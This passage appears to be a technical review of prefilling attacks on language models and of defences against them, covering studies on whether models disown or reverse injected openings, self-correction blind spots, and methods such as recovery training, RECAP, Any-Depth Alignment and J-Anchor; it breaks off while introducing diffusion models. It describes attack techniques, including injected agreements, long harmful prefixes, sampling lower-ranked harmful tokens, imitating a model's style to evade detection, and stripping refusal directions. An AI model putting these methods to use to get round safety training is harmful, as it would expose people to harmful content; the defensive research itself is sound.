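Signs that a request is harmful can persist deep into a reply, so a model could in principle use them to change course after an injected agreement. However, Singh (2026) writes in *Re-Mask and Redirect* that causal attention "mechanically prevents reconsideration of earlier tokens" in autoregressive models. Singh makes this claim in half a sentence of a paper about diffusion models, and neither argues for it nor tests it. If it were true, no safety training could teach an ordinary chat model to change course after an injected prefix.

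### The argument in three premises

Spelled out, the argument would be:

1. An autoregressive model never rewrites an injected prefix.
2. It never updates the hidden states it computed for the prefix.
3. Reconsidering the prefix would require one or the other.

It would follow that the model cannot reconsider the prefix.

The first two premises hold for ordinary decoding, because append-only software keeps the tokens in place and the causal mask keeps their hidden states fixed. The third premise is much weaker. A witness who misspeaks in court cannot remove the sentence from the transcript but can say it was wrong, and most people would call that reconsidering. A language model can do the same in later tokens. The position that predicts the next token can draw on both the request and the prefix, so the model can write "However" without changing any earlier position.

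Wang and colleagues give a harmless example. Claude Opus 4.5 consistently prefers labelling folders with text to colour-coding them. The researchers asked it which it would choose and began its reply with praise for colour-coding that broke off partway through a comparison with text labels. The model finished the clause with "cannot match", as the grammar required, and then wrote, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels", adding that they are easier to search and work for colour-blind users.

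Open models with causal attention can also reconsider text they did not write. Vicuna-13B often did so when Xue and colleagues included examples of this in the prompt. Cases like these show that the third premise is wrong about what such models can do, but they don't show how often models do it unprompted.

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system designed to make this kind of correction. A very small model writes the opening of a reply, and a larger model in the cloud continues it. If the opening is wrong, the larger model by default writes a one-sentence correction that starts with "Correction:" and then gives the full response. In a second mode it uses a bridging sentence of at most twelve words, and in a third it jokes about the mistake. The designers added these modes because earlier research suggested that models need extra guidance to recover from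 a wrong prefix.

### Noticing, disowning and reversing

"Reconsidering" injected text can mean at least three things. A model notices the text if its computation changes because the text differs from what the model would have written, even if its output doesn't mention this. It disowns the text if its output denies having written it. It reverses course if its later output abandons the text's position.

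A model protects people from a prefilling attack only if it changes course after the injected text and refuses. It could say that it did not write "Sure, here is" and still help with the request, or it could accept those words as its own, treat them as a mistake, and refuse.

Wang and colleagues measured disowning and reversal separately. They put 1,527 harmless either/or questions to a model in seven wordings each and kept only those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text favouring the other option at the start of the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. The complete earlier answer is a forged turn rather than a prefill.

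After the first model continued the text, a second model judged whether the continuation moved away from the inserted position, counting hedging as moving away. The researchers then asked the first model whether someone else had written any of its text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

When they altered its reasoning, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. This is the average of two rates, the share of altered replies that it disowned and the share of genuine replies that it accepted as its own, so guessing gives 50%. Opus 4.5 accepted all the genuine replies, which means that it disowned about 35% of the altered ones:

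(35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%

It reversed course in 48.6% of cases. One might expect the replies it disowned to be the ones in which it reversed, but the two often came apart:

| Where the researchers inserted text | Disowned it but followed it | Reversed without disowning it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| A forged earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

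Across all the models, insertion points and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and reversal was only 0.08.

Opus 4.5 often followed words injected at the start of its answer, the position closest to an ordinary prefilling attack, and later said they were not its own. The model was asked about the words after it replied, so it may have recognized them as foreign only then, and not while it was continuing them.

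### Reversal without recognition

Disowning depended mostly on style. When a different model rephrased the inserted text without changing the position it took, the odds that Opus 4.5 would disown it rose nearly fivefold, while reversal hardly changed. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1.0% of insertions written in capitals with many exclamation marks and 95.7% of those written in a cutesy internet dialect.

Reversal depended mostly on whether the injected text contradicted the model's own preference. Compared with text that matched Opus 4.5's preference, text that contradicted it multiplied the odds of reversal by about 32 but the odds of disowning the text by only 1.7. Opus 4.5 also reversed more often on questions it had answered more consistently beforehand, though it was no more likely to disown the text.

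Someone who imitates the model's style can keep it from recognizing injected text without removing its tendency to reverse course. The researchers showed Opus 4.5 five of its own earlier replies and had it write the misleading text in the same style. The share of misleading texts that the model disowned fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for the start of an answer, and from 9% to zero for a forged turn. The model also reversed course less often, but that drop was smaller.

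A second set of 331 questions covered moral judgments and statements about matters such as seeking power. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 reversed in 86.8% of these cases, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the alteration was 52.7%, close to chance. In one test, a forged earlier answer called it immoral to wake a niece for school. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 called waking her normal, responsible caregiving and added that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". When it reversed, the model almost never attributed the earlier words to someone else.

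This is encouraging for defences, because a model doesn't need to work out who wrote an agreement before withdrawing it. But the 86.8% figure does not predict how often a model would refuse after "Sure, here is". The questions asked for opinions and judgments, not harmful instructions, and the inserted text argued for a position the model normally rejects, which gave the model much more to object to than a short agreement would.

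### How much of the recognition is genuine

Some cues that models used would not be present in a typical attack. Claude's interface did not allow the researchers to prefill its hidden reasoning, so they put the altered reasoning in a visible block. When they let Opus 4.5 explain its verdicts, it cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for altered reasoning, almost always the visible tag that opened the block. For text at the start of an answer, it cited a mismatch in voice in 77% of its explanations. The model's stated reasons may differ from what determined its verdicts.

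Longer transcripts contained other cues. In one set, the evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful transcripts as well as other models' transcripts, so its denials were little evidence of who had written them.

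Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of transcripts in which its earlier turns contained serious misbehaviour. The researchers had no genuine examples of the model behaving this way to compare these with, so they could not tell whether it recognised that it had not written the text or would have disowned any misconduct attributed to it.

How the researchers asked also made a large difference. Under the most effective form of questioning, Opus 4.5 disowned 95% of the altered reasoning. In another test, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) warned that someone might have inserted text. The warning raised disowning by 24 to 28 percentage points and reversal by 17 to 45. But it also made Opus 4.5 more likely to move away from its own answer when the earlier turn was genuine, from 1% of cases to 12%.

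So Opus 4.5 can detect more when someone asks than the default test shows, but no one asks during a prefilling attack. These results suggest that a warning in the system prompt would help. A developer could include one, but someone running an open-weight model could leave it out.

### Comparing the reply with an earlier intention

These tests measure behaviour and leave open how a model could tell that words are foreign. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for an answer inside the model. They first studied entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

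H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.33, and equal probabilities give about 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

The experiment used eight pairs of prompts, each with an open prompt and a specific one. In one pair, the open prompt was to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the specific prompt was about haggis. On the open prompts, the chat model's choices were much more concentrated on a few topics than the base model's, which suggests that the chat model's topic was largely determined before it started to write.

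The researchers then took the first words of the chat model's reply to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and used them as the prefill after both prompts in the pair, so that its wording and style were the same in each case. These words matched what the model would have written after the specific prompt, but were likely to conflict with the topic it had chosen after the open prompt. In all eight domains, the chat model's later tokens had higher entropy when the prefill followed the open prompt.

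The result is good evidence that the chat model responds differently to an unplanned opening. If the pattern arose only because open questions allow more varied replies, the base model should have shown it too, but it showed the opposite. The result is not evidence that the chat model reverses course, since a model can be less certain of each word and still keep writing about haggis.

To test disowning, Asvin G. and Lindsey also instructed Llama-3.1-70B to answer a prompt and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. Before the report, they replaced the keys and values stored for the user's message with those from the other prompt in the pair. If the model was comparing its reply with an intention stored at the user's tokens, this replacement should change its report.

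Swapping the model's stored states changed its verdict in both directions. When the model had freely chosen a topic, the researchers swapped in states from a prompt about a different topic, and the model wrongly reported a prefill. They could produce this error in all eight domains, although the best moment for the swap varied. In the opposite test, they prefilled the reply with a topic the model had not planned, then swapped in states from the prompt that matched that topic. Before the swap, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five domains tested. The swap lowered this to 0.16 in one domain and below 0.01 in the other four.

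The swap worked even when the model had finished its answer and was about to report. The states for the answer were unchanged, so the model must have compared the answer with the stored intention when it reported. This may help explain why Opus 4.5 could follow an inserted opening and then disown it. A model may have the information it needs to identify a prefill but not make the comparison until a question requires it.

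Disowning also seems to use a different mechanism from the rise in entropy. The researchers had found a set of directions in the model's hidden states that tracked its entropy and how surprising each token was. When they applied only the part of the swap's effect along those directions, the verdict did not change. When they applied only the rest, they reproduced the full result. They ran the swaps only on Llama-3.1-70B with simple prompts, so newer models may work differently.

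*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports similar evidence in Claude. Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with a random word, then asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey then added a pattern representing the prefilled word to Claude Opus 4.1's hidden states at the tokens of the original sentence. The model now called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. To control for the disturbance itself, Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the matching pattern after the prefill, at the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Whether the model called the word an accident therefore depended partly on what its hidden states had represented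 before the word appeared.

In both experiments, fixed hidden states help the model detect a prefill. The stored intention comes before the injected text, and causal attention prevents that text from altering it, so later positions can compare the two. The fixed states described in the argument's second premise can therefore support reconsideration as well as limit it.

Neither experiment shows that models have reliable knowledge of themselves. In another test in the same study, Lindsey planted a concept in Opus 4.1's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected one. Even in the most favourable setting, the model detected and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time. A model's account of why it wrote something is also hard to trust, because models can invent reasons for prefilled words.

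### Errors that models correct only elsewhere

Models often fail to correct errors inserted into their own replies, even when they have the knowledge to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In one example, the error was answering 1 + 1 with 3. The model corrected this and explained addition at some length when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply without a correction when the error was in its own turn.

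Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the user condition and 20% in its own turn, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. The gap appeared even on the trivial questions, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain all of it.

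Two features of the test limit what the 64.5% means. First, the model has to write a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but it can stop after "The answer is 3." in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn contains the error from the effect of its position in the conversation. Second, the errors were planted. When Tsui moved models' own uncorrected errors into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% therefore doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, though planted text is the relevant case for prefilling.

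*The Self-Correction Illusion* kept the claim's position in the conversation more constant. The researchers planted a wrong claim in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in a memory block. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 settings, presenting the claim as coming from outside the model raised the correction rate by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points.

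Repetition alone did not explain the gain. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the correction rate by 6.7 points, which could have been due to chance. Each setting had only 30 problems, though. The researchers had also selected problems where the model failed to correct the error unprompted, so the figures exaggerate the effect on ordinary problems.

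Models in this study often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. A test that counts only explicit rejections would miss these silent repairs, just as one that counts only disowning misses many of the reversals that Wang and colleagues found. But models do not reliably make such repairs. In a separate test on problems it could solve, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from outside.

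### What changes when the attention mask does not

Models correct errors in the user's message even though they cannot rewrite those tokens or update their hidden states. The same limits apply to errors in the model's own turn, so they cannot explain why models handle the two differently. The blind spot therefore does not support the claim that causal attention prevents reconsideration.

Tsui's results for Qwen3 make the same point with the error always in the model's own turn. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason first, using the same weights. The table gives the share of problems on which they reached the right answer despite a planted error:

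| Model | Answering directly | Directly, with "Wait" added after the error | With reasoning turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Adding the single word "Wait" took Qwen3-32B from correcting almost none of the errors to correcting most of them, even though its weights, its causal attention and the error itself were unchanged. Across all 14 models, adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, but less.

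This result shows what the models can do after someone else adds "Wait", but not how often they would write such a word themselves. An attacker has no reason to add it. Models may seldom write such words because of their training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words that might mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui also found that further training on such examples reduced the blind spot.

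Whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's has a separate effect. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui averaged the difference between the hidden states for an error in the model's turn and those for the same error in the user's message. Subtracting this average from the hidden state at the last token of an error in the model's own turn made the models correct it more often. An average calculated from one set of mathematics problems also worked on others, so it seems to represent something about the speaker's role, not the content of the error. Adding "Wait" barely moved the hidden states in this direction, which suggests that "Wait" works in another way.

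None of these tests involved harmful requests, and correcting arithmetic is different from withdrawing an agreement. A wrong sum conflicts with something the model can calculate, while "Sure, I can help" is a problem only because of the request before it. The successful attacks on reasoning models show that reasoning doesn't guarantee the model will withdraw its agreement. In both those attacks and the arithmetic errors, the model can have the relevant information and still continue from the words in its turn.

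### What the argument still establishes

A weaker version of the third premise is true: a model would have to rewrite the prefix, or update the hidden states at the prefix's positions, to remove it or change how those positions represent it. With this premise, the argument shows that an injected prefix stays in the reply and in the model's context, but not that the model has to go along with it.

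A model that starts refusing immediately leaves only a misplaced "Sure" in front of its refusal, but if it starts after three paragraphs of instructions, those paragraphs are still in the reply and a reader may already have them. Every later position can also still attend to the agreement, so it can keep making compliance more likely after the model first writes "However".

Singh's remark is true if "reconsideration" means changing earlier tokens or their hidden states. But read that way, the remark does not explain why prefilling attacks succeed, because a model can leave "Sure, here is" in place and refuse in the next sentence.

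## Training and decoding methods that let a model turn back

A chat model can refuse immediately after an injected agreement to a harmful request, but ordinary safety training gives it little practice at doing so. Some researchers retrain models to make refusal more likely after a harmful opening. Others leave the weights unchanged and intervene during generation by adding tokens, adjusting hidden states or discarding part of the reply.

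### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues, who gave shallow alignment its name, trained a model on replies that start to help and then refuse. Each of these safety recovery examples joins a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful reply h, and a refusal r. Ordinary refusal training raises P(r | x). Recovery training also raises

P(r | x, h(1..k))

which is the probability of refusing once k tokens of the harmful reply are in place. With harmless content, an example might read "Step 1: Preheat the oven I cannot fulfil your request." The refusal breaks into the sentence without any transition. Only the refusal's tokens count towards the training objective, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening itself.

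Ordinary training alone is unlikely to teach a model to turn back, partly because replies that do so are rare in its data. Another reason is that standard training gives no signal at positions after a reply's harmfulness is settled, as Young (2026) proved in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the target response was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, with the number drawn evenly from that range. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own answers to preserve its normal behaviour. After training, prefixes of 5 to 40 tokens succeeded between 2.8% and 4.5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before. The success rate of optimised suffixes on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, although the training had not included any.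 The model's answers to ordinary instructions beat those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

These test prefixes were all shorter than the longest ones in training. Zhang and colleagues later gave a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B a 500-token harmful prefix, and it refused between 47% and 61% of the time across four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. So the training still helped with prefixes well beyond 100 tokens, but much of the protection was lost.

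How much recovery training increases false refusals depends heavily on the model. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) used recovery training as a comparison and measured how often models answered 50 harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous. The rate fell from 98% to 26% on Llama-3-8B and from 72% to 30% on Llama-2-7B, but did not fall on Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-14B. Qi and colleagues' comparison of ordinary answers would not have detected these drops.

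Further training can also remove the new behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced their model's safety less than the original model's. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the recovery-trained Gemma 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, its refusal rate after a 100-token prefix dropped from 90% to 10%. A developer who adapts such a model for a purpose such as customer service could remove the defence without meaning to.

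### When refusal is likely but compliance ranks just behind it

Recovery training changes which token is most probable after a prefix, which is what matters for ordinary sampling. However, *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) shows that harmful continuations can still rank near the top by probability.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that after the opening of a bread recipe, a model gives "mix" a probability of 0.45, "add" 0.30 and "I" 0.10, with 0.15 spread over everything else. Training then teaches it to refuse here. In the simplest case, this raises only the score of "I", and the softmax shrinks every other probability by the same factor. If "I" rises to 0.98, the others shrink by a factor of 45:

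| Next token | Before | After | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mix | 0.45 | 0.010 | 1 | 2 |
| add | 0.30 | 0.007 | 2 | 3 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.98 | 3 | 1 |

A user who samples from this model gets a refusal about 98% of the time. But the model's ability to continue the recipe has hardly changed, and "mix" has dropped only one place in the ranking of next tokens. The attack in the paper skips the likely refusal tokens and picks harmful ones from the 20 highest-ranked at each step. It extracted harmful content from models given recovery training.

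The paper proposes penalizing attention to the harmful prefix during training. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that rates how much real help a harmful reply gives, this improved three open models' average scores under the attack by up to 4.7 times. Targeting attention fits Kwon's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where blocking early attention to the prefix removed most of the harmful content. If later positions draw less on the prefix, its natural continuation should also rank lower.

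The attack requires control over how the software picks tokens. Someone who runs open weights has that control, but a customer who receives only finished text from a company does not.

### Matching the reply to the one without a prefix

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without some misleading addition to its input. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies four versions of it to prefilling. Three of them train the model to match its hidden states, its attention weights or the activity in its feedforward networks across the two inputs. They compare only the tokens that both inputs share, which here means the prompt.

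For prefilling, this provides almost no training signal. The prefix comes after the prompt, so causal attention makes the model's activations on the prompt identical with or without the prefix, and the difference the training is supposed to reduce is already zero.

The version that worked compares outputs instead. Write P₀ for the original model's next-token probabilities. At positions along an injected prefix, training pushes the model towards

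P(next token | x, ŷ(1..j)) ≈ P₀(next token | x)

The right-hand side has no prefix, so for most harmful requests it favours the first word of a refusal. A model trained to match it should be likely to begin with "I cannot" even after "Sure, here is". The researchers measured the difference between the two sides with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also added a small amount of ordinary refusal training, partly to stop the model from reducing that difference by complying both with and without the prefix.

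They tested the models on 50 harmful requests with prefixes that had not appeared in training, and measured how much the prefix increased compliance:

P(comply | x, ŷ(1..k)) − P(comply | x)

Output matching lowered this from 52% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 0% on Gemma-3-27B. Matching hidden states left Llama's rate at 50% and raised Gemma's to 80%. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed.

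A score of zero is a good result, but the measure subtracts compliance with direct requests, so a model that complied with every request would also score zero. The test is also small, at fifty requests, and MMLU does not measure whether a model has begun refusing harmless questions.

### Several routes to the same refusal

In many chat models, removing just one direction from the hidden states stops the model from refusing. Coalson and Hong call such a model fail-open, since losing one component leaves it unsafe. To avoid this, they train the model to build several directions that can each produce a refusal.

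For a direction r of length 1, removing it from a hidden state h gives

h − (h·r) r

Removing the direction r = (1, 0) from h = (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). The method finds a direction that the model depends on for refusal, removes it at every layer and position, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. In the next round it finds another direction, removes both, and trains again. After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful replies only from 0% to 1%. When each round of training removed only the newest direction, the model kept relying on the old ones, and the same test produced a harmful reply rate of 97%.

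This redundancy helped some models much more than others against prefilling. Across five models and prefixes of 5 to 25 tokens, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Qwen2.5-14B and two Gemma 2 models stayed at or below 5.5%. Llama-3-8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5%, even though it was the most robust of the five against six attacks on the prompt, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average.

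A model can have several internal mechanisms for refusing and still not refuse once its reply opens with an agreement. In all the training examples, the refusal began at the first word, so the models got no direct practice at turning back. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may also need training on prefixes.

### Rewarding recovery from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models give an attacker a longer text to tamper with. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model and placed them at the start of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The larger model's share of safe replies fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. When they began the smaller model's reasoning with text from the larger one, the smaller model's share of safe replies rose from 14.0% to 51.1%.

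RECAP uses prefilled reasoning in reinforcement learning. Some harmful requests come with reasoning that leads towards compliance, and some harmless ones with reasoning that leads towards a needless refusal. The reward depends on the final reply, so the model earns it only by abandoning the reasoning it was given.

To see how this teaches recovery, suppose the model makes four attempts from the same flawed opening. One ends in a safe reply and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The training compares each reward with the group:

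advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the safe attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training applies only to tokens after the injected opening, making those in the safe attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four attempts fail, the method discards the group because there is nothing to compare, so it can strengthen a model's recoveries only if the model already recovers occasionally.

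Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same machinery but seldom gets a recovery to score. The injected openings supply the missing situations. Peng and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same requests:

| Model and test | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B: safe replies after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen-14B: safe replies after flawed reasoning | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
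| Llama-8B: helpfulness on harmless XSTest questions | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-14B: helpfulness on harmless XSTest questions | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

Both are versions that DeepSeek trained to reason. The flawed reasoning used in the test came from a different model than the flawed reasoning used in training, so the models had not just learned to recognise one model's style. Their mathematics scores also held steady.

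Training worked best when half of the prompts had flawed openings. When every harmful request had one, the model did not learn to start its own reasoning safely. Openings with safe reasoning did worse than no openings, apparently because the model could earn its reward by continuing them. Longer flawed openings generally helped up to about 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined.

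Peng and colleagues then tested their defence against two attacks. When they replaced the entire reasoning, so that the model could write only its answer, 98.1% of the Llama model's replies and 96.5% of the Qwen model's were still safe. When they repeatedly inserted the flawed reasoning after the model had recovered, 97.4% of the Llama model's replies were still safe in the third round, compared with 69.7% when it had been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

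All of these figures are based only on the final reply, but Struppek and colleagues' attacks on reasoning models mostly elicited the harmful text in the reasoning. RECAP's reward does not penalise harmful text there, and its safety score would count a subsequent refusal as a success. This may be acceptable for a service that hides the reasoning, but not for a model that people run themselves.

### Deep prefills and a second assistant header

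Zhang and colleagues tested injected text much longer than an opening phrase. Well-trained models rarely write long harmful replies, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to produce them, averaging more than 3,500 tokens each. They gave each tested model the first part of a reply and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase.

On AdvBench, 25 prefilled tokens cut the refusal rate from about 100% to below 10% in most models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test would miss a refusal that came later or used unusual wording, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat higher.

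Any-Depth Alignment is a defence that needs no change to the model's weights. At intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary branch of the text and adds the assistant header, the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The model writes up to 20 tokens on this branch. If they contain a refusal, the software returns it and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the branch and the original reply continues.

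Causal attention explains why a second header can lead to a different judgement from the first. The original header comes before the reply, so its hidden states cannot draw on the injected text. The new header comes after that text, so its hidden states can attend to the request, the agreement and any instructions already given. In Ok and Lee's quiz experiments, repeating the options after the passage helped in the same way.

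Any added token could attend to the same text, so position alone does not explain the effect. Chat models have also learned to start refusing at the header. In Zhang and colleagues' probe tests, the word "assistant" gave one of the clearest signals of harm, much stronger than the signal from a line break. The signal at the header also grew clearer as the reply went on, which suggests that it reflects the whole reply.

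A faster version of the defence skips the short continuation and applies a linear probe to the header's hidden state. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Refusal after 500 harmful tokens, AdvBench | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Second header with a short continuation | 90.8% | 6.2% |
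| Second header with a probe | 100% | 0.4% |

Asking the model a plain question worked better here than the header with a continuation, so the header is not the only way to prompt a fresh judgement. The question worked poorly on reasoning models, which need to write at length before they give a useful answer. The continuation works only as well as the model's safety training. It brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% after a 500-token prefix but helped less with a DeepSeek model, on which the probe still detected nearly everything.

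After the model underwent 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful replies with a 100-token prefix. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, because the software reuses the key-value cache and processes only the header.

The false-refusal figures for the added checks seem to count only the requests that a check flagged, leaving out those that the model refused by itself. That would explain how a defence added to a model with a 14.0% false-refusal rate could score 0.4%. A later test by another team found much higher rates.

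### Holding the refusal signal in place

That test comes from Yang and colleagues, who had measured how internal signs of refusal fade along an injected prefix. Their defence, J-Anchor, is meant to stop this fading. It relies on the original role token, which comes before the prefix and so is unaffected by it, whereas Any-Depth Alignment adds a header after the prefix so that the header can attend to the harmful text.

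At that token, the software measures how strongly the model's hidden state points towards refusal words, such as "sorry", and harm words, such as "illegal". It does this with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a change in a middle layer would affect the words the model eventually predicts. The scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. For a single refusal direction, the rule is roughly

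target = ρ × max(refusal score at the role token, harm score at the role token)

correction = max(target − current refusal score, 0)

Here ρ sets the strength of the defence and was 3 for most of the models. If the role token has a refusal score of 1.5 and a harm score of 2, the target is 6. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.5 by the end of the prefix, the software adds 5.5 standard deviations of refusal to the hidden state. It makes these corrections at every position of the prefix, and during the reply when the signal drops below its original level. Requests that score below a threshold at the role token get no correction.

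Causal attention does not prevent this, because the software changes each state as the model computes it, and later positions use the changed state.

On three models, J-Anchor reduced the success rate of a short fixed prefix from between 54% and 89% to at most 3.8%. With 500-token prefixes, the rate fell from between 83% and 94% to at most 2.5%. J-Anchor was less effective on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of long prefixes still succeeded on one set of requests. Scores on two sets of mathematics problems stayed close to those of the undefended models.

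Yang and colleagues also applied the same corrections in random directions. On three of the four models, between 34.5% and 49.5% of short prefixes still worked, so the direction mattered. On Gemma 4, random corrections did almost as well as the real ones, cutting attack success to 0.3%. The classifier detects only harmful content, so a nonsensical reply also counts as a successful defence, which may partly explain the results with random corrections.

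The team compared false refusals on harmless XSTest questions, this time counting every refusal:

| Model | No defence | Second header with a continuation | Second header with a probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 37.6% | 60.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% | 48.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% |

Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they used different models from the Gemma-2-9B in Zhang and colleagues' table, but a jump from 6% to 48% is hard to explain by small differences in set-up. Any-Depth Alignment probably stops attacks with long prefixes, since both teams found this, but its low false-refusal rate looks much less certain. The probe's results suggest it may need tuning for each model.

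J-Anchor is instead vulnerable to disguised requests. Its target comes from the model's first reaction to the request, so if the disguise is good enough, the score stays under the threshold and the defence never switches on. Monitors that check only the request have the same weakness.

### Discarding the text

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes a way for a causal model to take back what it has written, not just contradict it. The model learns to produce a reset token when its reply has become unsafe, and then to start the reply over. Software deletes everything up to and including the reset token before the user sees the reply. If a model wrote "The moon is bigger", then the reset token, then "The sun is bigger", the user would see only "The sun is bigger".

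The deleted text stays in the model's context while it writes the new reply. The model still only adds tokens to the end, and the deletion changes what the user receives. The backspace in Cundy and Ermon's SequenceMatch also removes the token from the context.

The paper argues that keeping the unsafe text in context can help the model write a safer second attempt, and it reports that replies after a reset were almost always safe. But an injected agreement that stays in the context can also keep pulling later tokens towards compliance. Allowing a single reset fits more easily into the usual methods for training chat models than allowing unlimited backspaces, which turns writing into a sequence of decisions about when to delete.

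Restarting a long reply because of one bad sentence is wasteful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model go back to any point and replace only the text that broke a rule, and developers can adjust how readily it does this for each rule. The model has to write out the offending passage again, which takes time. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) replaces this step with two special tokens, one for the kind of violation and one for the distance to go back.

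Many services show a reply word by word as the model writes it, so deletion would offer little protection unless they delayed the display.

### Safeguards outside the weights

Deletion also depends on software that acts on the reset token, so an attacker who runs the model can keep the text before that token. Such an attacker can also leave out the second header and J-Anchor's corrections, because both run in the code around the model. Zhang and colleagues consider their own method realistic mainly where an operator controls the servers.

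Recovery training, output matching and RECAP are harder to avoid because they change the weights that people download. An attacker has to choose lower-ranked tokens or train the model further to get around them.

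## Models that attend in both directions, and whether they revise an injected opening

Recovery training can teach a causal model to refuse after an injected agreement, but the agreement stays in the reply. A masked diffusion language model fills in its reply over several passes, so it could in principle replace the opening on a later pass. In practice this depends on the sampler, the software that selects which tokens to keep after each pass, and the usual samplers do not allow it.

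### How a masked diffusion model fills in a reply

Most safety research on these models uses LLaDA and Dream, which have 8 and 7 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, set out the standard procedure:

1. The software places a fixed number of blanks after the request.
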